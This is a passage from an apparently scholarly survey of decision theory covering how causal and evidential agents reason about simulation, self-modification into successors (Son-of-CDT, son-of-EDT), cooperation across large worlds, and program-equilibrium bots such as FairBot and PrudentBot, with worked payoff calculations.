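A defender of CDT can challenge the premise that the rewrite has no effect on the prediction. Suppose the researcher makes the prediction by running the original code in a simulation that includes the opportunity to install the patch. An agent considering the patch then cannot be sure whether it is in the simulation. If it is, its choice determines what the researcher predicts.

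Neal had already made an argument of the same form in 2006, when he argued in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that a participant in Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's simulation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for an agent that thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is simulated, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, one-boxing gives up $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is

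0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

A CDT agent takes one box if its credence that it is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so the credence doesn't need to be one half.

This is still causal reasoning. Cooper and colleagues point out that the agent influences either the prediction or its own physical choice, but never both, whereas an LDT agent treats a single choice as settling both. Neal calculates that an EDT agent in the same position would put the advantage of one-boxing at $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, which is nearly twice the CDT figure when the accuracy is near 1. The EDT figure is higher because the EDT agent counts the likelihood that the other instance will make the same choice, while the CDT agent counts only the effects of its own choice.

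The reply also works for retro blackmail, but it needs a higher credence because the amounts are closer together. Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that both instances want to save the real agent's money. Suppose too that the agent expects the other instance to reject the patch. If the agent is simulated, installing the patch stops the researcher from deploying the virus and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is real, the virus is coming anyway and the patch costs an extra $50 million. The expected gain from the patch, in millions, is

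100 × s − 50 × (1 − s) = 150 × s − 50

This is positive when s is above one third. An agent with a credence of one half values the patch at $25 million and installs it. The patch is worth even more to an agent that expects the other instance to install it too.

If that is right, Son-of-CDT ignores fewer correlations than it seemed to. According to Arbital, the successor takes both boxes from an Omega who examined the original agent. This assumes that the CDT agent, when it writes the successor, is sure that it is not part of Omega's inference. If Omega runs the original agent through the moment of the rewrite, the agent may be inside that run when it chooses the code. It then has a causal reason to install code that takes one box.

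### What the simulated instance wants

The reply depends on what the agent would care about if it were the simulation. The predictor will presumably end the simulation once the simulated agent has chosen, so a simulated agent that cares only about itself has nothing to gain from the boxes. Neal accepts that an agent with such values should decide as if it were real, in which case CDT recommends taking both boxes.

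Neal finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that the simulated participant thinks almost exactly as the real one does, and that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so a person with no concern for a near-duplicate should have none for his future self either. This argument is not strong, because people do distinguish between their own future and a duplicate's, and decision theorists normally take an agent's values as given. Neal's assumption is much easier to accept for the trading agent, at least if its programmers wrote it to maximise the balance of a particular account, since both instances would then be working to increase the same balance.

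The assumption fails for the twins because each wants only its own payoff. A twin that doesn't know whether it is the original or the copy gains 1 by defecting either way. If both cared only about the original's payoff, cooperating would be better. The original loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when the copy cooperates, so a twin that thinks it is equally likely to be either one would expect cooperation to add 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the original's payoff.

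### Extending the reply to predictors that run no simulation

To see how far this approach can go, Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs about one's own location that would let a CDT agent follow the policy that is best in advance in any kind of Newcomblike problem.

They define the best policy in advance as the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent following it. This is an evidential standard, and a CDT agent might install a different policy. In their example, a predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes. Committing to one box at any time after birth has no effect on the prediction, so a CDT agent would commit to taking two. The evidential and causal standards agree only if the CDT agent evaluates policies from a moment before any of the correlations arose. So if the approach succeeded in every case, a CDT agent could act as if it had rewritten itself before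 anyone could copy or examine it, without actually rewriting itself.

The easiest extension is to an imperfect predictor, say one who is right 75% of the time, so that in advance one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model the predictor as tossing a coin. On heads she fills the opaque box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and follows its choice. Philosophers disagree about how to assign a probability to being the simulation, as they do in the parallel Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice without remembering the first waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half, which makes the chance of being the simulation 1/4. "Thirders" count the expected number of instances in each position and get 1/3. One-boxing is better on both views, by $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667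 for thirders.

Many correlations don't come from a simulation. For these, Cooper and colleagues look at how quickly the other party's behaviour changes as the agent's probabilities of choosing each act change. The faster it changes, the more credence the agent gives to being that other party. They prove that if the other party's behaviour, as a function of those probabilities, has a derivative everywhere, such beliefs always make the policy that is best in advance acceptable to a CDT agent. A policy is acceptable if an agent that expects to follow it sees no causal gain in departing from it.

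An acceptable policy need not be a good one, as one of their own examples shows. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She expects each of Theodora's choices to be distributed as if Theodora had simulated her three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise done the opposite. Two choices make six simulations, so Dorothea gives a credence of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. A CDT agent with these beliefs can accept three policies: cooperating with probability about 0.88, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and always defecting. In advance, the first is worth about 2.19, the most of any possible policy, the second about 1.68,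 the least of any, and the third about 2.08.

The method also has limits that no choice of beliefs can remove. A predictor's response may jump, for example if she fills the box only for agents that are certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that if such jumps are possible, there is a problem whose best policy a CDT agent cannot accept under any reasonable theory of self-location. They call a theory reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, treats its own act as making the copy's matching act more likely, and gives no credence to positions that cannot occur. They also assume that each party randomises independently every time it acts, and show that the result needs this assumption.

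In some cases the beliefs themselves are hard to accept. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down knows which one she is, and if she therefore rules out being the other, she should defect according to CDT. To avoid this, they allow an agent to give credence to positions in which it would be seeing something else. They suggest, as one justification, that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does. But a twin who sees red shoes on her feet and gives a credence of one half to being the twin in blue shoes is not uncertain in any ordinary sense. Her "credence" measures how closely the other's choice follows hers, and a CDT agent that uses such numbers is already taking non-causal correlations into account. The result is mathematically informative, but it only weakly supports the claim that CDT could handle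 these cases all along.

### Which predictors the reply covers

Neal (2026) applies the reply more narrowly. He recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on categories of people, because no simulated participant exists. He also recommends taking both if the simulation reproduces a person's behaviour without being conscious, because the participant knows that he is conscious and so can't be the simulation.

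The last point does not obviously apply to programs. A program without experiences can't use them to rule out being the predictor's copy. Neal notes that a predictor could easily copy a program that runs on an ordinary digital computer and predict it perfectly by running the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings. But he leaves open whether the two runs would contain two conscious beings or one, and whether the right decision for such a program is the same as for a person.

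A predictor can also reason about code without running it. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction of people requires simulation because a person's choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks. A program with a simple decision rule doesn't have these complications. If the researcher knows that the trading agent follows CDT and is sure that it is real, they can predict that it will reject the patch just by comparing 150d with 100d. That calculation contains no instance of the agent, so the agent can't wonder whether it is that instance. Soares and Fallenstein say their researcher inspects the source code, which could mean simulating the agent or only reasoning about its code.

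The table shows what a CDT agent chooses if it knows the predictor's method, cares about the real agent's money, and uses only ordinary evidence about where it is.

| How the predictor uses the original agent | Could the agent be part of the prediction? | Newcomb's problem | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it in surroundings it cannot tell from the real ones | Yes | One box | Installs the patch |
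| Runs it in surroundings it can tell from the real ones | No, if it sees the real ones | Both boxes | Rejects the patch |
| Deduces its choice from the code | No | Both boxes | Rejects the patch |
| Looks up how similar agents have chosen | No | Both boxes | Rejects the patch |

A predictor who simulates the original agent will probably get the wrong answer if the agent can tell that it is in a simulation. The simulated agent could take one box so that the predictor fills the real one, and the real agent could then take both. A predictor who relies on simulation therefore has a good reason to make the simulation look the same as the real situation.

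An agent that doesn't know the predictor's method can weigh the possibilities. Let m be the probability that the predictor runs an indistinguishable simulation. If the agent counts expected instances as thirders do, its credence in being the simulation is m/(1 + m). In Newcomb's problem, the agent then one-boxes if m exceeds 0.001. In retro blackmail, an agent that expects its other instance to reject the patch will install it only if m exceeds 0.5. Above that level, the agent is also safe from researchers who only read the code, because they can deduce that it will install the patch and refuse to pay.

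## Correlated agents that cannot be affected, and the successor of evidential decision theory

Most of the correlations discussed so far began when somebody copied, scanned or studied the agent. Two agents can also choose alike without any contact, because they reason alike. Suppose a reasoner much like the CDT agent lives so far away that no signal from either will ever reach the other. The agent's rewrite can't affect that reasoner. The agent also can't suppose that it is inside the other's prediction, because the other isn't simulating anybody.

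### Superrationality

The best-known argument for cooperating in such a case comes from a one-round prisoner's dilemma that the cognitive scientist Hofstadter set twenty friends in 1983 and describes in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and that choice applied against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

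Hofstadter argues that if the players choose by reasoning alone, they will all make the same choice, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. So either all rational players choose C or all choose D, and since each prefers the $57 from everyone choosing C to the $19 from everyone choosing D, each should choose C. He calls reasoners "superrational" if they take into account that they belong to a group of such reasoners. He thinks they should choose C even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table.

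A defender of CDT can agree that all rational players will give the same answer and say that the answer is D. One of the friends, David Policansky, defected because D pays more than C whatever the others do. The fact that $57 is more than $19 is a reason to choose C only if a player should evaluate a choice as if the others' choices came with it, which a defender of CDT denies.

Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he guessed, almost correctly, that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then held that number fixed, calculated that defecting paid about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. A CDT agent does the same when it accepts that its own inclinations are evidence about other people but still ignores that evidence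 when it compares its options.

### Cooperation across a large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies superrationality to agents who can never interact. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe large enough to hold very many agents, including one that is merely infinite in space. His model is a donation game with 20 players, each of whom either cooperates, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or defects, which adds $5 to their own. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

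Let d be the amount by which a player's own cooperation raises the probability they assign to any given other player cooperating. Cooperating gives up $5 and raises the player's expected receipts by 19 × 2 × d dollars, so an EDT agent cooperates when d is above about 0.13. With 1,000 other players instead of 19, the threshold would fall to 0.0025. Weak correlations can therefore change an EDT agent's decision if there are enough other agents.

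Distant agents can't send each other money, but some care about what happens elsewhere. In Oesterheld's example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a bit more, which is worth 1 to it, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value art or science. Somewhere else, an agent who values art may face the opposite choice, with plenty of art already and much suffering that it could easily relieve. Both do better by their own values if each helps the other.

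*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) shows that a large number of agents does not make the loss from cooperating disappear. Agents who share the first agent's values will make the same sacrifice, so it has to count their losses as well as its own. The trade is worthwhile only if the help from agents with other values outweighs those losses, with each group weighted by how common the agent believes it to be. With gains of 100, losses of 1, and equal correlation with everybody, the trade fails only if more than about 99% of the correlated agents share the agent's values. An online post, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds"), argues that something like this may well be true of humans, because those who reason like a given person probably either have roughly the same values or have values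 too hard to predict for a trade. This objection concerns the size of the gains, but CDT has a more basic reason not to cooperate.

### How far CDT would go

Oesterheld rejects CDT, but he asks how much of his proposal a CDT agent could adopt by rewriting itself. He claims only that, for some Newcomblike problems, CDT recommends switching to a procedure that acts as if it took non-causal considerations into account.

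In Oesterheld's example, the agent will play the donation game at a thousand times the stakes with copies of itself that Omega will make tonight. Omega leaves the agent a book on commitment by self-hypnosis. As in Soares and Fallenstein's copying case, the agent gains by committing itself before it is copied. Committing to cooperate raises its payoff from $5,000 to $38,000. Oesterheld adds that a single general commitment, in effect Son-of-CDT, can replace many particular ones.

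Like Soares and Fallenstein, Oesterheld notes that the commitment doesn't cover Newcomblike problems already under way. He concludes that the commitment doesn't imply cooperation with agents in other parts of the multiverse, except possibly in the case of many-worlds physics.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used throughout bear him out. As with the twins copied before the change, installing defection is worth 1 more than installing cooperation, which is worth 2q if the other player cooperates with probability q. Code that cooperates with probability x is therefore worth

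EU(x) = 2q + 1 − x

This is largest when x is 0, whatever q is. A more sophisticated program does no better, because it also cooperates with some probability, and the formula applies however the program arrives at that probability. Letting the program respond to news about the other reasoner doesn't help either, because cooperating still lowers the payoff by 1, although the news may change q.

The formula does not include the strength of the correlation. Suppose the two choices match 99% of the time. Agents that install cooperation then average 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and agents that install defection average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02. A CDT agent can know both figures and still install defection. It thinks that agents who installed cooperation were lucky to have the counterparts they did, and that each would have got 1 more by installing defection. Even if the choices always match, it installs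 defection and gets 1.

Treutlein's model reaches the same conclusion using game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's act is the best reply to what the others do. If each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the different universes, every player in such an equilibrium pursues its own values in its own universe. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can instead be a "dependency equilibrium", a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which players compare their acts by conditional expected utility, as evidential decision theory does.

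Oesterheld mentions another way a defender of CDT might come to cooperate. Few people are certain of their decision theory, and someone who gives some weight to EDT may want to hedge. He cites an argument by Treutlein that in a large enough universe the non-causal theories would dominate the hedging calculation. But this reason applies to a person who doubts CDT, and a CDT agent choosing new code by the CDT formula never considers it.

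### The many-worlds exception

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. In an encyclopedia chapter on the interpretation, Blackshaw and Franklin say that its modern version is committed to many parallel worlds and that it is not a fringe view. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists agreed with the interpretation.

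If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, near-copies of every agent appear all the time. Oesterheld reasons that a CDT agent gains causally by committing its later selves to cooperate. Because these later selves will be spread over a great many branches, the agent would end up cooperating with many agents it can no longer reach. He cautiously suggests that a weaker version of his proposal applies to causal decision theorists after all. This version excludes other humans and extraterrestrials in distant parts of the universe, since they don't come from the agent that made the commitment.

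Whether a branch falls under the exception depends on when it separated. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7am. If a branch splits off at 8am, the agent's double there has the new code, so the rewrite causally affects what the double does. If the branch split off at 6am, the double made its own decision about rewriting, and the agent's rewrite had no effect on it. That double is in the same position as a clone made at 6am, so the successor defects against it.

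Even the 8am branch is open to some doubt. A blog post, *The nature of splitting worlds in the Everett interpretation* (2021), sets out different ways of describing a measurement. On one description, a single world starts to split. On another, many worlds existed all along, exactly alike, and begin to diverge at the measurement. If the second is right, each world had its own agent at 7am, and each agent made its own rewrite. The match between the doubles would then be an upstream correlation, which a CDT agent would ignore. The first description seems to suit CDT's counterfactuals better, because nothing distinguishes the supposedly separate worlds until 8am, and it is hard to see what it would mean to change the code in only one of them.

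If the branches do descend from the change, the agent still gains little from the exception. Doubles in separate branches can't trade. One can benefit the other only by promoting something that the other values wherever it occurs, and doubles who share such values will do this without any commitment. If their values have drifted apart since 7am, a compromise might suit both doubles, but the agent that chose the code had the 7am values and would rather both doubles kept serving those. The exception therefore covers the agent's own descendants in other branches but not the strangers with different values, who are the source of the gains Oesterheld expects.

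### When an EDT agent rewrites itself

An EDT agent will cooperate with a sufficiently similar distant reasoner without changing its code, but it can have other reasons to change it. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who is very good at forecasting the donation game tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. After hearing this, the player learns almost nothing more about the others from its own choice, so an EDT agent defects. The other players hear similar forecasts, and most of them defect too. If the others reason as it does, an agent that had committed beforehand to cooperate whatever the forecast was would have had reason to expect a better forecast.

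To choose new code, an EDT agent uses the same sum as a CDT agent but without the do-operator:

EU_t(π) = Σ P_t(o | code at t = π) × U(o)

Installing π can now be evidence about what similar agents install, even if they made their change long ago or in another galaxy. Return to the distant reasoner, and let a be the probability that it cooperates given that the agent installs cooperation. Let b be the probability that it cooperates given that the agent installs defection. The two options are worth

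Install cooperation: a × 2 + (1 − a) × 0 = 2a

Install defection: b × 3 + (1 − b) × 1 = 2b + 1

Cooperation is better when 2a is greater than 2b + 1, that is, when a − b is greater than 0.5. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the agent expects 1.8 from cooperation and 1.6 from defection, so it installs cooperation. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.6, it expects 1.9 and 2.2, so it installs defection, although the other is very likely to cooperate. The decision depends on how much the agent's own choice changes the probability that the other cooperates. If the two choices match with the same probability m whichever one the agent makes, then a is m and b is 1 − m, and the condition becomes m > 0.75, the same threshold that Lewis's formula gave for the ordinary dilemma.

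### Son-of-EDT and its parent's correlations

The procedure that an EDT agent would install is called son-of-EDT, by analogy with Son-of-CDT. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that son-of-EDT is not just an EDT agent that stops updating on what it sees, because the parent and its successor can be correlated with different agents.

He leaves aside cases where agents predict or observe each other. In his examples, the agents' choices are correlated only because they may be running similar algorithms. Alice, an EDT agent, and Bob are each choosing a successor. The two successors will then play a dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice and Bob can each deploy either a program that always defects or an updateless EDT program, which chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to its creator's original beliefs. If both deploy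 the updateless program, their successors will almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy the updateless program, and she doesn't regard her own choice of successor as evidence about Bob's choice or about what any successor will do.

She can work out what her updateless program would do. If Bob has deployed one too, his almost certainly cooperates if hers does. Her program therefore calculates an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = $4 for cooperating and about $0 for defecting, so it cooperates.

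Alice makes a different comparison, because her choice of program isn't correlated with anything Bob's side does. Bob's updateless program can go through the same calculation, so she expects an average of $5 from his side whichever program she deploys. Deploying the updateless program is worth 5 − 1 = $4 to her and deploying the defector is worth $5, so she deploys the defector, even though the two updateless programs are almost perfectly correlated.

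The result depends on that last assumption, which is a strong one if Alice and Bob reason alike. Suppose instead that Alice's deploying a cooperator would raise the probability that Bob deploys one by d. She would then deploy one whenever 10 × d was greater than 1. This is the same condition as the one derived above, with different payoffs. In both, d times the gain from the other player's cooperation must exceed the loss from one's own. In the dilemma with payoffs of 0 to 3, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so d must exceed 0.5. Either way, Alice's decision depends on her own correlation with Bob at the moment of the change.

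Finnveden infers that son-of-EDT tries to benefit the agents with whom its parent was correlated when the parent rewrote itself. If son-of-EDT later turns out to resemble a stranger with whom its parent had no correlation, it would not cooperate with that stranger, though an ordinary EDT agent in its place might. He suspects that this holds beyond his example but offers no general proof, and he says he isn't sure what the exact algorithm would look like.

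### Evidence about the parent

Son-of-EDT does not have to rely on its parent's first guess about who the correlated agents were. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so cooperating is worthwhile if d is above one third. Each can press a cheap button that gives evidence about how similar their algorithms are. If the button shows "true", d is 0.5, and if it shows "false", d is 0.1. Suppose both results are equally likely. Then, before the cost of the button,

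Pay whatever it shows: 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 3 − 1) = −0.10

Pay only if it shows "true": 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) = 0.25

A parent that expects its successor to have such a button will want the successor to press it if pressing costs less than $0.25. The evidence has to be about the parent's own correlation with Bob, not the successor's.

When correlations run in one direction, the successor helps agents whose choices are evidence about its own. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice believes that her choice raises the probability of Bob's making the matching choice by 0.5 and tells her nothing about Carol's. Bob has the same relation to Carol, and Carol to Alice. If Alice pays Bob, this is evidence that Bob pays Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If she pays Carol, this is evidence that Bob pays her, and her expected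 gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she pays Carol.

Now suppose each of the three links is either perfect or absent, with equal probability, and each person can pay $0.10 to learn about one link. Alice could check her link to Bob and pay Carol only if it is real. But if Bob follows the matching policy, he will check his link to Carol and pay Alice only if that link is real, so Alice gains only 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.1 = $0.15. If she instead checks whether Carol's link to her is real, Bob's matching policy is to check Alice's link to him. He then pays her exactly when her choice was evidence about his, and she gains 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = $0.90. A successor therefore benefits most from learning whose choices were evidence about its parent's choice. Finnveden finds this conclusion strange.

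The calculation fails if the successor takes into account what its parent actually chose, because nobody else's choice can then be evidence about the parent's choice, and every such correlation falls to zero. Finnveden tentatively proposes that, if no agent predicts or observes another, the successor may use any information except the parent's choice and its effects.

### The two successors compared

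Both successors evaluate choices from their parent's position at the moment of the change, and neither acts on a resemblance that only the successor has. Both cooperate with copies of the new code, the CDT successor because its parent's rewrite causes what the copies do, and the EDT successor because its parent's installing the code is strong evidence of what they will do. The successors differ in how they treat correlations that already existed at the time of the change. The table applies when the players can't read each other's code and the EDT agent has not yet learned what the other party did.

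| The other party | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the new code that cannot tell itself from the original | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A twin copied before the change, which makes its own change | Defects | Cooperates if a − b is above 0.5 |
| A distant reasoner similar to the parent | Defects | Cooperates if a − b is above 0.5 |
| A distant reasoner similar only to the successor | Defects | Defects |
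| A Newcomb predictor who used only the old code | Takes both boxes | Takes one box if she is right more than 50.05% of the time |

Son-of-CDT benefits, by its parent's reckoning, from learning whether the self-modification affects another agent's behaviour, whereas Son-of-EDT benefits from learning how closely the other agent's choice was correlated with its parent's.

Delay can hurt an EDT parent as well as a CDT one, but for a different reason. An EDT agent can still treat its choice of code as evidence about an old scan. But once it learns what the predictor or the other players did, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and it will install code that defects, just as a CDT agent would.

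## Cooperation when agents can read each other's new code

A CDT agent can have a causal reason to cooperate even with a twin copied before the rewrite, provided that the twin's program reads the agent's new code before acting. The rewrite then affects what the twin's program does, and a CDT agent takes that effect into account. Two CDT agents can therefore reach mutual cooperation without giving any weight to non-causal correlations. This can also work between dissimilar agents, since their programs can read each other's code too.

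### Program equilibrium

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they are not. Both programs cooperate, and with the payoffs used so far each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else makes the texts differ, so the opposing program defects and the player gets at most 1.

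Neither player can gain by switching to a different program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The reasoning is entirely causal, because each player holds the other's program fixed and considers only how it will react to their own.

Comparing source code is a fragile way to recognise a partner. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that both programs will defect if one contains an irrelevant comment or if they are written in different languages. Twins who wrote their new code separately would cooperate only if they produced the same text.

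### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with a proof. The paper's program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one. If it does, it cooperates. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

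Two FairBots cooperate with each other, provided they can search through long enough proofs. This outcome is harder to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither contains an instruction to go first, so both searches might seem likely to fail. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and around 95% predicted defection.

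A program could instead run the other program and copy its answer, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. One remedy is to give each program a small chance of cooperating without simulating, which eventually ends the chain. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study simulating programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* because a simulating program responds identically to any two programs that behave the same, even if their code differs.

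### Why two FairBots cooperate

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. For any statement S, if the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The two programs' code guarantees that

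If B is provable, then A is true.

If A is provable, then B is true.

A proof that both FairBots cooperate also gives a proof that each one does. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so if it is provable that both cooperate, then both do. The proof system can establish this conditional by inspecting the code, and Löb's theorem then gives it a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.

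Löb's own proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline how the proof applies here. Let L be the sentence "if the programs can prove this sentence, they will both cooperate".

1. Suppose the programs can prove L. They can then also prove that L is provable, and combining the two gives them a proof that both will cooperate.
2. FairBots that have a proof of cooperation cooperate. So if the programs can prove L, they both cooperate.
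3. That is exactly what L states, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of L.
4. The programs can therefore prove L, and they both cooperate.

Whether the programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. The same argument that gives two FairBots a proof of cooperation gives these programs a proof of defection.

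Barasz and colleagues prove their theorems for agents that can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at some maximum proof length. If the limit is too low, two FairBots find no proof and defect, but above some threshold they cooperate, even if their code and limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) derives the result again and checks it by computer. Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, but a program can try a known proof first and finish almost at once.

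### The twins at 6am, 7am and 8am

Suppose somebody copies the agent at 6am. At 7am each twin rewrites itself without seeing what the other installs. At 8am the new programs read each other's code and then play the prisoner's dilemma. The agent thinks its twin will install FairBot with probability q, unconditional cooperation with probability r, and unconditional defection with probability 1 − q − r. The table gives the agent's payoffs, assuming the programs can search through long enough proofs.

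| Agent installs | Twin installs FairBot | Twin installs cooperation | Twin installs defection | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 + q + r |
| Unconditional defection | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2r |
| Unconditional cooperation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2q + 2r |

The agent can't affect what its twin installs, so q and r are the same whichever program the agent chooses. It can affect how a FairBot responds at 8am, so the payoff against FairBot is 2 for a program that cooperates and 1 for a program that defects. FairBot has a higher expected payoff than unconditional defection whenever q exceeds r. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the agent expects 1.6 from FairBot and 1.2 from defection. If q is 0.1 and r is 0.3, it expects 1.4 from FairBot and 1.6 from defection, so it installs defection.

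FairBot is never worse than unconditional cooperation, and it is better if the twin might defect. A twin that works this out has little reason to install unconditional cooperation, so the agent should expect r to be small. If r is zero, FairBot is the better choice as long as there is any chance that the twin installs it too.

Arbital's conclusion that Son-of-CDT defects against a clone made before 7am holds only if the clones can't read each other's new code. If a clone made at 6am reads the agent's new code at 8am, the agent's rewrite can't affect which program the clone chose, but it can affect how that program responds.

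Barasz and colleagues think that FairBot wastes an opportunity by cooperating with programs that would cooperate whatever it did. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the other program will cooperate with it, and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against an unconditional cooperator. For the agent it is worth

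2q + 3r + (1 − q − r) = 1 + q + 2r

PrudentBot scores r more than FairBot and q more than unconditional defection, so an agent that could install it would not need to compare q with r. In 2022, however, Critch and colleagues still listed the existence of a version with a limited proof search as an open problem. PrudentBot is also not the best reply to every program, since somebody could write one that cooperates with everything except PrudentBot.

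The agent also has a reason to write clear code, because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. If a program would cooperate but its code is too tangled for FairBot to analyse within its limit, FairBot defects. Two programs with the same policy can therefore get different payoffs, unlike in the simpler cases where only the policy mattered.

### Choosing a program and acting inside one

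The CDT agent prefers FairBot at 7am, but a CDT agent in FairBot's place would want to defect when the game is played. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, printing their answers at the same time, so that neither answer affects the other. According to the causal counterfactual, a FairBot that printed "defect" would still meet cooperation and get 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that no program can get 3 against FairBot, because if a program defects, there is no valid proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects too.

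Critch presents the case as a challenge to CDT, but it challenges CDT only as a rule for choosing the printed answer. CDT can still be the rule for choosing the program, because at 7am nobody has read the new code and the choice still affects what the readers do. The new program must not use CDT for the final step, however. If it does and it meets a FairBot, it defects, as it would against a copy of itself. The FairBot has read its code and found no proof that it cooperates, so it also defects, and each gets 1.

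An LDT agent that met the same FairBot would cooperate, and would get 2 if the FairBot could prove this from the agent's code. Son-of-CDT would do the same, but because it follows the policy that was best at 7am, before the FairBot had read anything.

### Defection remains an equilibrium

Two CDT agents won't necessarily settle on FairBot. If both install unconditional defection, neither can gain by installing something else. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium corresponds to a program equilibrium in which each program performs its player's act.

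For the twins, this equilibrium is a weak one. An agent that is certain its twin will defect gets 1 from either FairBot or defection, so it has no reason to prefer either. It will install FairBot if it thinks q is even slightly larger than r. But CDT doesn't specify what the agent should believe about q. The agent can raise q when it notices its own inclination to install FairBot, much as Buresh did in Hofstadter's game, but it must then use the higher q to evaluate every program.

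The difficulty is smaller if the twins change one after the other. Suppose the agent installs FairBot at 7am. Its twin reads that code and then chooses its own program, which FairBot will read in turn. The twin can get 2 by installing a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate, and only 1 by installing one that defects. A CDT twin therefore installs the cooperating program, and the agent also gets 2.

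Many unequal outcomes are also possible. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of expected payoffs that the players can produce through their acts, including random choices, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others cannot prevent them from getting. Here that amount is 1. In one such equilibrium, one twin always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, for expected payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Agents that are not alike face a bargaining problem over which outcome to accept.

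### Whether the code is readable and really runs

Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setting. Analyzing the code is also difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament let arbitrary programs read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, but program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

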